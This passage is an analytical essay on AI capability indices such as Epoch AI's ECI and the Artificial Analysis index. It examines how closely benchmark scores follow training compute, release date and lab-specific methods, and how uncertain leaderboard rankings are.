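where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Put another way, the log-odds of the score are α(C − D), so a model's capability is on a straight-line scale even though its percentage scores aren't.

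Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, which is 4.6 above the difficulty, so its expected score is σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%, on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI knows the scores and has to estimate capability from them. Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(y/(1 − y))/α, where y is the score. For a model that scores 65% on WeirdML and 70% on ARC-AGI, this gives 153.1 from WeirdML alone and 149.4 from ARC-AGI alone. The value that minimises the squared errors in the two scores is about 150.1. This is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because a score on a steep benchmark gives a more precise estimate of capability when the model's capability is near the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI has to estimate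 the capabilities of all models and the difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks at the same time.

The formula doesn't determine the scale by itself, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. An ECI of 160 is therefore meaningful only in terms of its distance from other models' scores.

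Epoch AI does not use compute, release date or developer when fitting its index. If the index assumed a link with compute, it could not be used to test that link.

The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for 14. Most of the 14 are old tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, on which all the leading models would now score near the top, so cherry-picked results there can't much change how those models rank. Epoch AI's practice of keeping only the highest score when a model has several on the same benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, may matter more. A model tested in many settings has more chances at a good score.

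Ho and colleagues acknowledged their method's main weakness, which is that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. They used one because it was the simplest thing to try, and it worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81. The estimated capabilities also predicted the length of task that a model can complete, as measured by the research group METR, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. This was a useful outside check at the time, but Epoch AI has since added METR's measure to the index, so the check is no longer independent.

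The prediction errors tended to group by lab. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability implied on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the labs were aiming at different things. If so, compute could predict the general level of a lab's models quite well without predicting which lab leads on a particular kind of task.

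### The Bayesian revision and the clipping objection

Until November 2026, Epoch AI found the single best set of values by least squares. It estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, refitting the values to many random samples of the data, drawn with repeats allowed. The resulting intervals could be lopsided. In the data behind *The ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points per year* (Barry, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 143.8 and a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8, which extends above GPT-5.4's score of 156.5. This is probably because some samples left out the few results that held Qwen3-Max's estimate down.

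On 4 November Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that they made the change because the new uncertainty estimates are better justified and the method allows direct comparisons between models. It generates thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of one best fit, and more plausible sets come up more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across the sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

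The change is most useful for comparing models with similar capabilities. To judge whether model A is better than model B, a reader can count the sets in which A has the higher capability. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a cruder test, because part of the uncertainty is about the benchmarks. If Epoch AI has overestimated the difficulty of a test that both models took, both capability estimates will be too high, and the comparison may barely change.

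The revision also made a miss of a given size count for more near 0% and 100% than in the middle, because the new model assumes scores vary less near those extremes. For a benchmark whose scores typically vary by 10 points around 50%, it assumes variation of about 4 points around 95% and 2 points around 99%. The model uses a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips scores to between 0.001 and 0.999.

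Tim H (2026) objected to this on 17 November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice can matter because the beta distribution's formula contains the logarithm of the share of wrong answers, which changes from −6.9 to −9.2 when a perfect score is entered as 0.9999 instead of 0.999. Under least squares, the same change makes almost no difference, because the two values are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart.

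On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and the 10-point variation just described, the capability that best fits a perfect score on its own depends on how the score is entered. For the same answers, it is about 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty if the score is entered as 0.99, 21 points above with 0.999, and 23 points above with 0.9999.

A real model has other scores, which would normally make the effect smaller. Epoch AI also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model. But the index still counts the perfect scores of models that qualify, and the best models have the most of them. The index includes ExploitBench, for example, where OpenAI reports 100% for Astra. The objection is therefore minor when comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model, but fairly serious when deciding between two leaders a point or two apart.

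### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and services, publishes a much simpler composite that averages each model's results on the same small set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists nine tests in version 4.1.1 of the index. They include GPQA Diamond, a broad exam called Humanity's Last Exam, and tests of office work, command-line tasks, scientific coding and customer service at a bank. The score on another test, AA-Omniscience, depends partly on how often a model gives a false answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Astra's rate of such answers was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

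Artificial Analysis runs the models on the same tests, so it doesn't need to estimate how hard each test is or link separate groups of results. It also controls the test conditions, which Epoch AI can't do for scores from outside leaderboards. But each test can shift the index a lot because there are only nine. If all nine counted equally, a 45-point gap between two models on one test would by itself produce a 5-point gap in the index. Models also approach the maximum score on individual tests, so Artificial Analysis has to replace tests over time, and scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable.

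### When the rankings disagree

The choice of ranking can change which model comes first, as it does for Astra and Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's first comparison of the two, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026), put Astra first on the overall index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the maths version of the index, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

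Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these specialised versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate the model's capability from the maths or software benchmarks alone. A software score above the general score means that the model does better on software than on the rest. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing the work of the head of its capabilities team, reports that most generations of Claude have done unusually well at software engineering and less well at maths, but that the gap in maths shows signs of closing.

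Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 61 on its main index, five points below Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the software company Arbisoft, reports that Fable 5.1 led Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index while Astra led the Arena's web development ranking.

| Ranking | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | First of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 | Astra |
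| ECI, software engineering only | 164 | 167 | Fable 5.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 66 | Fable 5.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 | Fable 5.1 |
| Arena, web development | 1,797 | 1,762 | Astra |

Even the three rankings of coding ability disagree, possibly because voters in the web development Arena judge how a page looks and works, while the other two rankings depend more on whether code passes tests. Astra's 35-point lead in that Arena means it should win about 55% of head-to-head votes.

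Improvado, another software vendor, reports that the two models tie at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, presumably in a different version of the index. It also lists Fable 5.1 first on an Arena ranking of agents, though the error bars overlap. Either lab could therefore say it had the best model in the world, depending on which ranking it used.

Rankings agree much better across a wide range of models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But Epoch AI notes that a wide spread of release dates raises these figures. A 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. Agreement should be weaker among models of the same age, for the same reason that compute predicted rank less well among the top three invented models in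 the first section.

All these rankings use standard tests or short interactions with users, and a good result may not carry over to ordinary work. Arbisoft points out that no public test measures how often a software team would accept Astra's or Fable 5.1's code as written. It advises teams to try both models on tasks from their own backlog, then compare the number of changes they accept, the review time and the total cost.

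### When a lead is smaller than its uncertainty

Some apparent leads could easily be due to chance. In Barry's data from 1 September 2026, which come from the older bootstrap method, Claude Fable 5 is first with an ECI of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is second with 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that Fable 5 is really ahead is only about 61%. Even a perfect predictor of capability would then have an almost 40% chance of disagreeing with the published order of these two models.

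Under the same assumptions, a model at this level needs a lead of about 4.4 points to be 95% likely to be the better one. Barry finds that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a lab needs to be nearly four months ahead of a rival to have a lead that large. Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 was well short of this, at about seven weeks of progress. The new Bayesian comparisons might require a smaller lead if the two models' errors largely cancel.

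Uncertainty is also fairly high for the top-ranked models. GPT-5 has no uncertainty interval because it fixes the scale, and models close to it have narrow ones. The interval for GPT-5.1 is 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for Fable 5. Scores can also change after publication, because each new result affects the whole fit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data from 1 September and 162 about two weeks later, a bigger change than the difference between first and second place.

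On 1 September the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored about 162 on the index, and the next lab's best model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3. That gap is large enough to be fairly sure of. But the best models from Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta all scored between 155.2 and 157.3, so the order of those six labs meant very little.

By 11 November a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI published that score a week after changing the index's method, so a fair comparison with Astra's September score of 166 would require scoring both models in the same fit.

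## How closely scores follow compute across all models

Chance can decide which of two leading models ranks higher when they are a point apart on an index. The score gaps across all models released since 2022 are much wider, and training compute accounts for a good part of them. The share it accounts for depends heavily on which models a researcher includes.

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), an early attempt to measure this, fitted curves of benchmark scores against compute. Ho and colleagues sum up the result as "moderately predictable". They also credit Owen with the point that forecasting is especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-shaped curve. While every model scores close to zero, or no better than guessing, the scores contain almost no information about when they will start to rise.

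### One line per family

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for a scaling law that models from different developers could share. They collected 77 base models, which had only been pre-trained, from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They combined scores on eight benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This combination captured nearly 80% of the variation, and they treated a model's score on it as a measure of general capability.

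Within a family, capability rose along a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

where S is capability, C is compute, and θ and ν are constants that differ from family to family. They show this line for twelve families, and R² is between 0.94 and 1.00 in all of them.

Some of these values come from very few models. Llama 2 has an R² of 1.00 but only three sizes, and three random points would give an R² above 0.9 about one time in five. But twelve families would not all have high values by chance, so compute does predict capability very well when little else about the training changes.

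The constants vary a lot. With compute in units of 1e21 FLOP and logarithms to base ten, three of the fitted lines are:

- Llama 2: S = 0.52 × log C − 0.92
- Qwen, from Alibaba: S = 0.32 × log C − 0.24
- BLOOM, a family trained on many languages: S = 0.17 × log C − 0.47

At 1e23 FLOP the logarithm is 2, so a Qwen model would have a capability of 0.40 and a BLOOM model −0.13. Ruan and colleagues convert such capabilities into the compute that a reference family would need to match them. A Llama 2 model would need 3.5e23 FLOP to reach 0.40 and 3.3e22 FLOP to reach −0.13, though the second figure is extrapolated below the smallest Llama 2 model. With the same training compute, the Qwen model therefore matches a Llama 2 model that used about ten times as much compute as the one the BLOOM model matches.

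Scores follow compute much more closely within one model family than across labs. Models in a family share data, architecture and engineers, so size and compute are almost the only things that vary. A chart of many labs' models combines all the families' lines, and the distances between the lines show up as scatter.

The slopes also differ, from 0.13 for Meta's OPT to 0.58 for Code Llama, probably in part because of how much compute each family used and not only how well its developer used it. The six flattest lines belong to families trained mostly with less than 1e23 FLOP. Their scores are near the bottom of the S-shaped curve, where extra compute makes little difference for any developer.

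### Epoch AI's fits across labs

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots many developers' models on one chart, using Epoch AI's own test results and compute estimates. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they got the answer format wrong. Above 1e24, scores rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of competition problems, scores rose by around 17 points per tenfold increase, but the trend was much noisier.

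At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with twice as much compute as a rival would be expected to score 3.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond. That is barely more than the standard error of the difference between two leading models' scores, which is about 3 points.

Denain doesn't give an R² for either trend, but one can be calculated from Epoch AI's table of results. The table stops in October 2024, so it lacks later models that Denain discusses, such as DeepSeek-R1. Twenty models have both a compute figure and a GPQA score. An ordinary least-squares line through them rises by 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an R² of 0.39. Dropping the six models below 1e24 FLOP reduces the slope to 4 points and the R² to 0.10. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between those six models and the rest. Some of that difference is due to formatting,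 as with Yi-1.5-34B, which scored 6% on a test where guessing earns 25%.

The slope of 4 points is much lower than Denain's 12, presumably because the later models on the chart include stronger ones with more compute. Fourteen models are too few to be sure, but a slope that depends this much on the sample is a poor predictor of one lab's score.

For MATH Level 5, twelve models have both a score and a compute figure, and R² is 0.17. Release dates explain much of the scatter around the fitted line. The five models released by April 2024 all fall below the line, by between 6 and 17 points. Of the seven released from June onwards, five are above it, and the two from September are furthest above. One of those two, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 58% with about a third of the compute of GPT-4, which had scored 21% fifteen months earlier.

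Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B show the same thing within one company. They came out three months apart, and the table gives both 7.9e24 FLOP. The newer one scored 39% on MATH Level 5 and the older one 22%, a difference as large as Denain's trend gives for ten times the compute. (Epoch AI ran them with slightly different sampling settings, which may account for a little of the gap.)

### The models that are missing

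Most entries in the table have no compute estimate, so they can't be plotted against compute. The estimate is missing for 28 of 48 entries on GPQA Diamond and 30 of 42 on MATH Level 5. Among the twelve highest GPQA Diamond scores, only Llama 3.1 405B's 51% has an estimate. The other eleven belong to versions of o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large 2. Denain warns that the trends exclude many of the best models for this reason.

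The missing models probably don't lie on the line. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58% on GPQA Diamond. That score corresponds to nearly 6e26 FLOP on the line through the twenty models, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Yet Anthropic said that even the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was not a 1e26 FLOP model, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost certainly well above the line.

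The missing data could make the overall correlation look too strong or too weak. Large closed models such as Claude 3 Opus probably had a lot of compute and high scores, so including them might strengthen the correlation. Including small ones such as GPT-4o mini, which scored 40%, might weaken it. In either case, the chart can't show whether compute separates Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Newer models have more of everything

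Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and capability has risen too. Anything else that improves steadily over time will also correlate with compute, whether or not compute causes the improvement.

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. It finds that task length grows about fivefold for every tenfold increase in compute. But METR had already found that task length doubled about every seven months before 2024. Frontier compute grows fivefold a year, so it takes 17 months to grow tenfold, and at METR's rate task length would grow 5.5 times in that period. The fit with compute therefore adds very little to what the date alone predicts.

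The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Suppose capability really depends on both compute and date:

capability = β × log C + γ × t

where t is the release date in years and the logarithm is to base ten. Someone who fits a line to compute alone will get a slope of β + γ × δ, where δ is how many years newer a model with ten times the compute is on average. The slope is right only if models with more compute are no newer, or if methods don't improve.

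In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated β by comparing models within a family, where methods stay the same. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. On their original capability scale, the average slope was 0.39 per tenfold increase in compute, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-5 (2.65). When they fitted one line to all models with a compute estimate, the slope rose to 0.51, a bias they had expected.

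The bias should be worse for the most capable models at each date. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.30 units a year for a fixed amount of compute. Frontier compute takes 1.4 years to grow tenfold, so a line through the successive record-holders would have a slope of about 0.39 + 0.30 × 1.4, or 0.8 units per tenfold increase in compute, which is about twice the within-family effect of 0.39.

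The slope also determines how much of past progress is attributed to better methods rather than more compute. Ho and colleagues express the progress from better methods as a yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls. The table gives their slopes per tenfold increase in compute.

| Models used to estimate the slope | Capability gained per tenfold compute | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
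|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 20× (7–50) |
| All models with a compute estimate | 0.51 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed to match a given model by about 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. A rate of 1× would mean that methods did not improve and compute explains all the gains, while 50× would mean that a developer could match last year's model with a fiftieth of the compute. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no good reason to leave it out. A regression on both compute and release date gave about 20× a year, but they caution that the two rise so closely together that their effects are hard to separate.

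Comparing equally capable models doesn't solve this. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute, mostly because of a large difference between the two labs. Ho and colleagues point out that a naive calculation would turn this into an efficiency gain of 5 to the power 12, or more than 200 million times, per year.

In a regression on 809 models, Mertens and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, after controlling for release period and developer. Release date therefore does not fully explain the link between compute and scores.

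### The best score at each level of compute

All these lines describe typical models, but a lab that wants to lead cares about the best score it could reach with its compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated that best score in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and tested over 2,000 more models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models at a given level of compute should fall on or below.

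Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve with quantile regression, which penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02). This puts the curve near the top of the points, whereas ordinary least squares would put it through the middle. They didn't simply take the highest score because a single result can be an outlier. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning test where the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

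To test whether the curve shifted over time, the researchers divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first covering mid-2024 and earlier and the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to the models in each period and counted how many models in the next period scored above it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 1e24 FLOP | Did the curve move? |
|---|---|---|---|
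| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Little |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56% | Little |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Little |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Somewhat, early on |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition maths | 54% | Yes, upwards |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models under the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many newer models scored above the curve on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser degree, on IFEval, the two benchmarks on which post-training helps most. Base models are close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on maths and instruction-following, so a developer with a better post-training method can gain much more on those tasks without extra pre-training compute.

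On the stable tasks, the curve relating compute to scores is a ceiling, and a model can fall anywhere below it. Zhang and colleagues' description of the relationship as "nearly deterministic" is therefore too strong for comparing labs. Knowing compute also improved the ceiling less than one might expect. On models from the next period, the S-shaped curve missed its intended coverage by 2.2 percentage points on average, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6.

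The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Many of the models are third-party modifications of the same few base models, and more than 600 models on the leaderboard started from Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues count only the base model's pre-training compute, so they plot all of these at the same compute value. The results are good evidence about what developers can get out of a given base model, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models nobody can download and modify in this way.

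Zhang and colleagues fit scores against compute for the smaller set of frontier models, including closed ones, with public results and known compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond clearly rose with compute. They found no such pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of AIME, an American maths competition.

### Arena ratings

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest published fit of Arena ratings against compute. It covers 38 models that had both an Arena rating and Open LLM Leaderboard scores. Developers often train small models on more data than is compute-efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used a method from Owen's paper to replace each model's actual compute with the least that would have achieved the same loss. Arena ratings rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this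 adjusted compute, with an R² above 0.91.

That number applies only to frontier models, and the rule for selecting them nearly guarantees a good fit. A model counts as on the frontier if no model with less compute has a higher rating, so the ratings of the selected models can never fall as compute increases. Unless there are ties, the rank correlation between compute and rating is exactly 1, regardless of how people vote in the Arena.

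Only five of the twenty models in Epoch AI's GPQA table meet the same rule: Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Restricting the table to these five raises R² from 0.39 to 0.81. The fifteen excluded models include GPT-4, which had more compute than any of the five except Llama 3.1 405B. An R² of 0.91 for Arena ratings is therefore compatible with a much looser relationship among all 38 models.

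Pimpale and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, fitting their formulas to older models and predicting the benchmark scores of newer ones. Across all the newer models, predictions from compute had a typical error of 10 percentage points, compared with 15 for predictions from release date. For newer frontier models alone, using compute to predict an Arena rating and then using that rating to predict a benchmark score gave an error of 20 points, the worst of the six methods they tried. Starting from release date instead of compute reduced the error to 9.5 points. There were few frontier models to test on, so the exact errors are uncertain, but compute was clearly not a good way to forecast the leaders, despite an R² above 0.91.

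For their final forecasts they dropped compute and used release dates, partly because developers no longer published training compute for most frontier models.

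## Splitting score differences between compute, shared progress and the lab

Release dates predict scores well because, over time, labs train with more compute, published methods improve, and each company adds private methods and data, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". They tried to measure these three contributions separately, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They report that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier, but they attribute only 32% of the variation across all 809 models to compute. The two figures come from different calculations, and neither compares the leading labs at one date.

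### One equation for all the models

Most of the models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Mertens and colleagues added closed models from other leaderboards and collected token counts by hand from papers and developers' pages. Developers of leading closed models publish neither size nor token count, so for those models they relied on *Models Table*, a list of more than 700 models on the website LifeArchitect.ai. Many of the list's figures are outsiders' guesses. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

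The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, rescaled so that random guessing earns zero. The equation is

Y = β₀ + β × log C + δ + ν + ε

where Y is a model's score in log-odds, C its training compute (six times parameters times tokens) and β the compute slope, with logarithms to base ten. The period effect δ takes one of three values, depending on when the model came out, and stands for progress shared by the whole field. The lab effect ν has one value for each of ten major developers and for groups of small, medium and large other developers. Whatever is left over is ε, the model effect. Both δ and ν need a baseline, so Mertens and colleagues set them to zero for the earliest period and for small developers.

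For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they enter at 10^27.6 FLOP, the fitted values give

−21.10 + 0.789 × 27.6 + 0.692 + 0.805 = 2.17

or a score of 90%. GPT-4.5 actually scored 84.6%, which is 1.70 in log-odds, so its model effect is −0.47.

A lab effect is an average over the whole two and a half years. If a lab's methods improve faster than everyone else's, most of that improvement is counted in the model effects. This makes lab effects less useful for working out which lab leads at a given date, because that depends on each lab's advantage at the time.

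### How the Shapley method divides R²

The equation has an R² of 0.53 across all 809 models. This explained variance is hard to divide among compute, period and lab because their contributions overlap.

For the five invented models in the first section, compute alone gives an R² of 0.962, release year alone gives 0.991, and both together give 0.992, so the separate figures can't be shares of a total. The split depends on which variable the analyst enters first. Entering compute first credits it with 0.962 and leaves 0.029 for the year (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding), while entering the year first credits it with 0.991 and leaves 0.001 for compute.

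The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, averages over every possible order:

- compute: (0.962 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.48
- release year: (0.991 + 0.029) / 2 = 0.51

The shares now add up to the full R². The method gives each of two factors half of what they jointly explain, whichever one raised the scores, so the even split doesn't mean that compute and year mattered equally. In a regression with both, the invented models' compute slope turns slightly negative. A Shapley share reasonably describes a fit, but it is weak evidence about causes.

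Mertens and colleagues have three groups of factors and so average over six orders. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in log-odds, the lab for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% is unexplained. For the 122 models from the ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. They also split those 122 models in half by compute. Over the four samples, the lab's share ranges from 14% to 34% and the unexplained part from 32% to 47%. (Their introduction gives the lab's range as 14% to 18%, without the higher values.)

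Training compute accounts for less than half of the variation in scores, even among major developers. The models covered a wide range of compute, which should make its effect on scores easier to detect: a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

Some of the unexplained variation comes from how the data were assembled. The leaderboard's 770 entries derive from 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues often gave a modified model the same token count as its base. In those cases, compute can't explain any difference between their scores. Other differences come from choices that a FLOP count leaves out, such as the mix of training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, 2025) found that adding such design features to model size and token count improved score predictions by a relative 3% to 28%. It also found a trade-off between language and coding ability when code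 made up 15% to 25% of the training data.

### Turning effects into compute factors

An effect in log-odds doesn't mean much to most people, so Mertens and colleagues convert it into an amount of compute. Multiplying compute by M raises the log-odds by β × log M. Setting this equal to an effect and solving for M gives

M = 10^(effect / slope)

The period effect for the latest models is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10 to that power is 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score.

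The midpoints of those two periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so this works out to a factor of about 3.5 per year. That is close to three other estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which range from just under 3 to about 4, and it falls within the wide range that Ho and colleagues gave. Oddly, the effect for the middle period is 0.702, so on these numbers all the shared progress happened by mid-2024. The standard errors are large enough, however, that some progress could have come later.

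The same conversion works for lab effects. The factors in this table compare each lab with small developers outside the ten.

| Developer | Lab effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61× |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60× |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23× |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13× |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10× |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9× |
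| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7× |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6× |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5× |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3× |

This ranking is strange. Nvidia and Microsoft come first, although neither had the best general-purpose model in these years, and DeepSeek, well known for doing a lot with little compute, comes last.

DeepSeek's position probably results from an error in the compute figures. Its large models are mixtures of experts, so only their active parameters should count. Mertens and colleagues enter DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which fits its total of 685 billion parameters. DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which give 3.3e24 FLOP, about an eighteenth as much. Overstating a model's compute makes it look less efficient by the same factor. If DeepSeek's other models had the same error, its compute factor would be around 40 instead of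 2.3. Some of them are not mixtures of experts, so the true figure is probably between the two.

Microsoft's factor may be too high for a different reason. Its small Phi models learned partly from text written by larger models. Mertens and colleagues count these teacher models as part of a company's secret sauce, which is defensible, but it leaves the teachers' compute out of Microsoft's total.

For xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. With the slope held fixed, a 95% interval for OpenAI's compute factor runs from about 0.2 to 550, so OpenAI could be less efficient than a typical small developer or hundreds of times more efficient. Much of this uncertainty is probably common to all three labs. They train with far more compute than small developers, so their estimated advantage depends on extending the fitted line a long way, and a small error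 in the slope would shift all three estimates together. The difference between two of the labs may therefore be more certain than either one's distance from the baseline. But OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is only 0.065 in log-odds, a compute factor of 1.2, and the errors in these labs' compute estimates are much larger than that.

### Smaller and larger models give different answers

Splitting the major developers' models at the median training compute changes the results a lot. The last column applies the conversion above to the period effect in each sample.

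| Sample | Models | R² | Compute slope | Shared progress by the last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 0.68 | 1.10 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 51× |

Among larger models, ten times the compute raises the log-odds by only 0.47, less than half as much as among smaller ones. Doubling the compute raises the log-odds by 0.14, a gain of just under two percentage points for a model scoring near GPT-4.5.

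A narrower range of compute weakens a correlation but doesn't by itself flatten the line, so the lower slope needs another explanation. More compute may simply help less at this level. Counting the total parameters of large mixtures of experts would also flatten the line, because it overstates those models' compute without changing their scores. Random errors in the compute estimates have a similar effect, and they matter more when the models are closer together in compute. The data can't show which of these is responsible.

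The estimates of shared progress range from 1.7× to 51×, so the published 7.5× is much less certain than it looks. The period effects are small and statistically insignificant in two of the four samples. In the sample of larger models, the low slope also inflates the estimate, because the conversion divides by the slope.

The lab effects are even less stable. Nvidia ranks first in the full sample, but among the larger models it is the baseline, and the other nine labs are all at least 2.0 log-odds above it. With a slope of 0.47, Nvidia would need more than 20,000 times as much compute to match any of them. That is implausible, and probably arises because the data included very few large Nvidia models, at least one of which scored poorly.

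### One lab can train two very different models

Mertens and colleagues also compared the model effects, the score differences that remain after accounting for compute, period and lab. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile gets as much from its compute as a model at the 10th percentile would get from 41 times as much. The gap is 1.27 in log-odds, roughly the difference between scoring 35% and 65%.

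That is about four times OpenAI's estimated advantage over a small developer, so the choice of model within a lab can matter more than the choice of lab. Mertens and colleagues suggest several reasons, including experiments that went well or badly, specialised models and different ways of fine-tuning. The same comparison gives a factor of 186 on MATH Level 5, where labs can gain a lot from targeted training.

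The 41 is too high as an estimate of how much results vary between two training runs with the same purpose, because it includes differences that aren't due to skill or luck. Any error in a model's compute figure becomes part of its model effect, so overestimating one model's compute by a factor of ten makes it look ten times less efficient than the lab's other models. A maths or coding specialist may also score poorly on a test of general knowledge without being a bad model.

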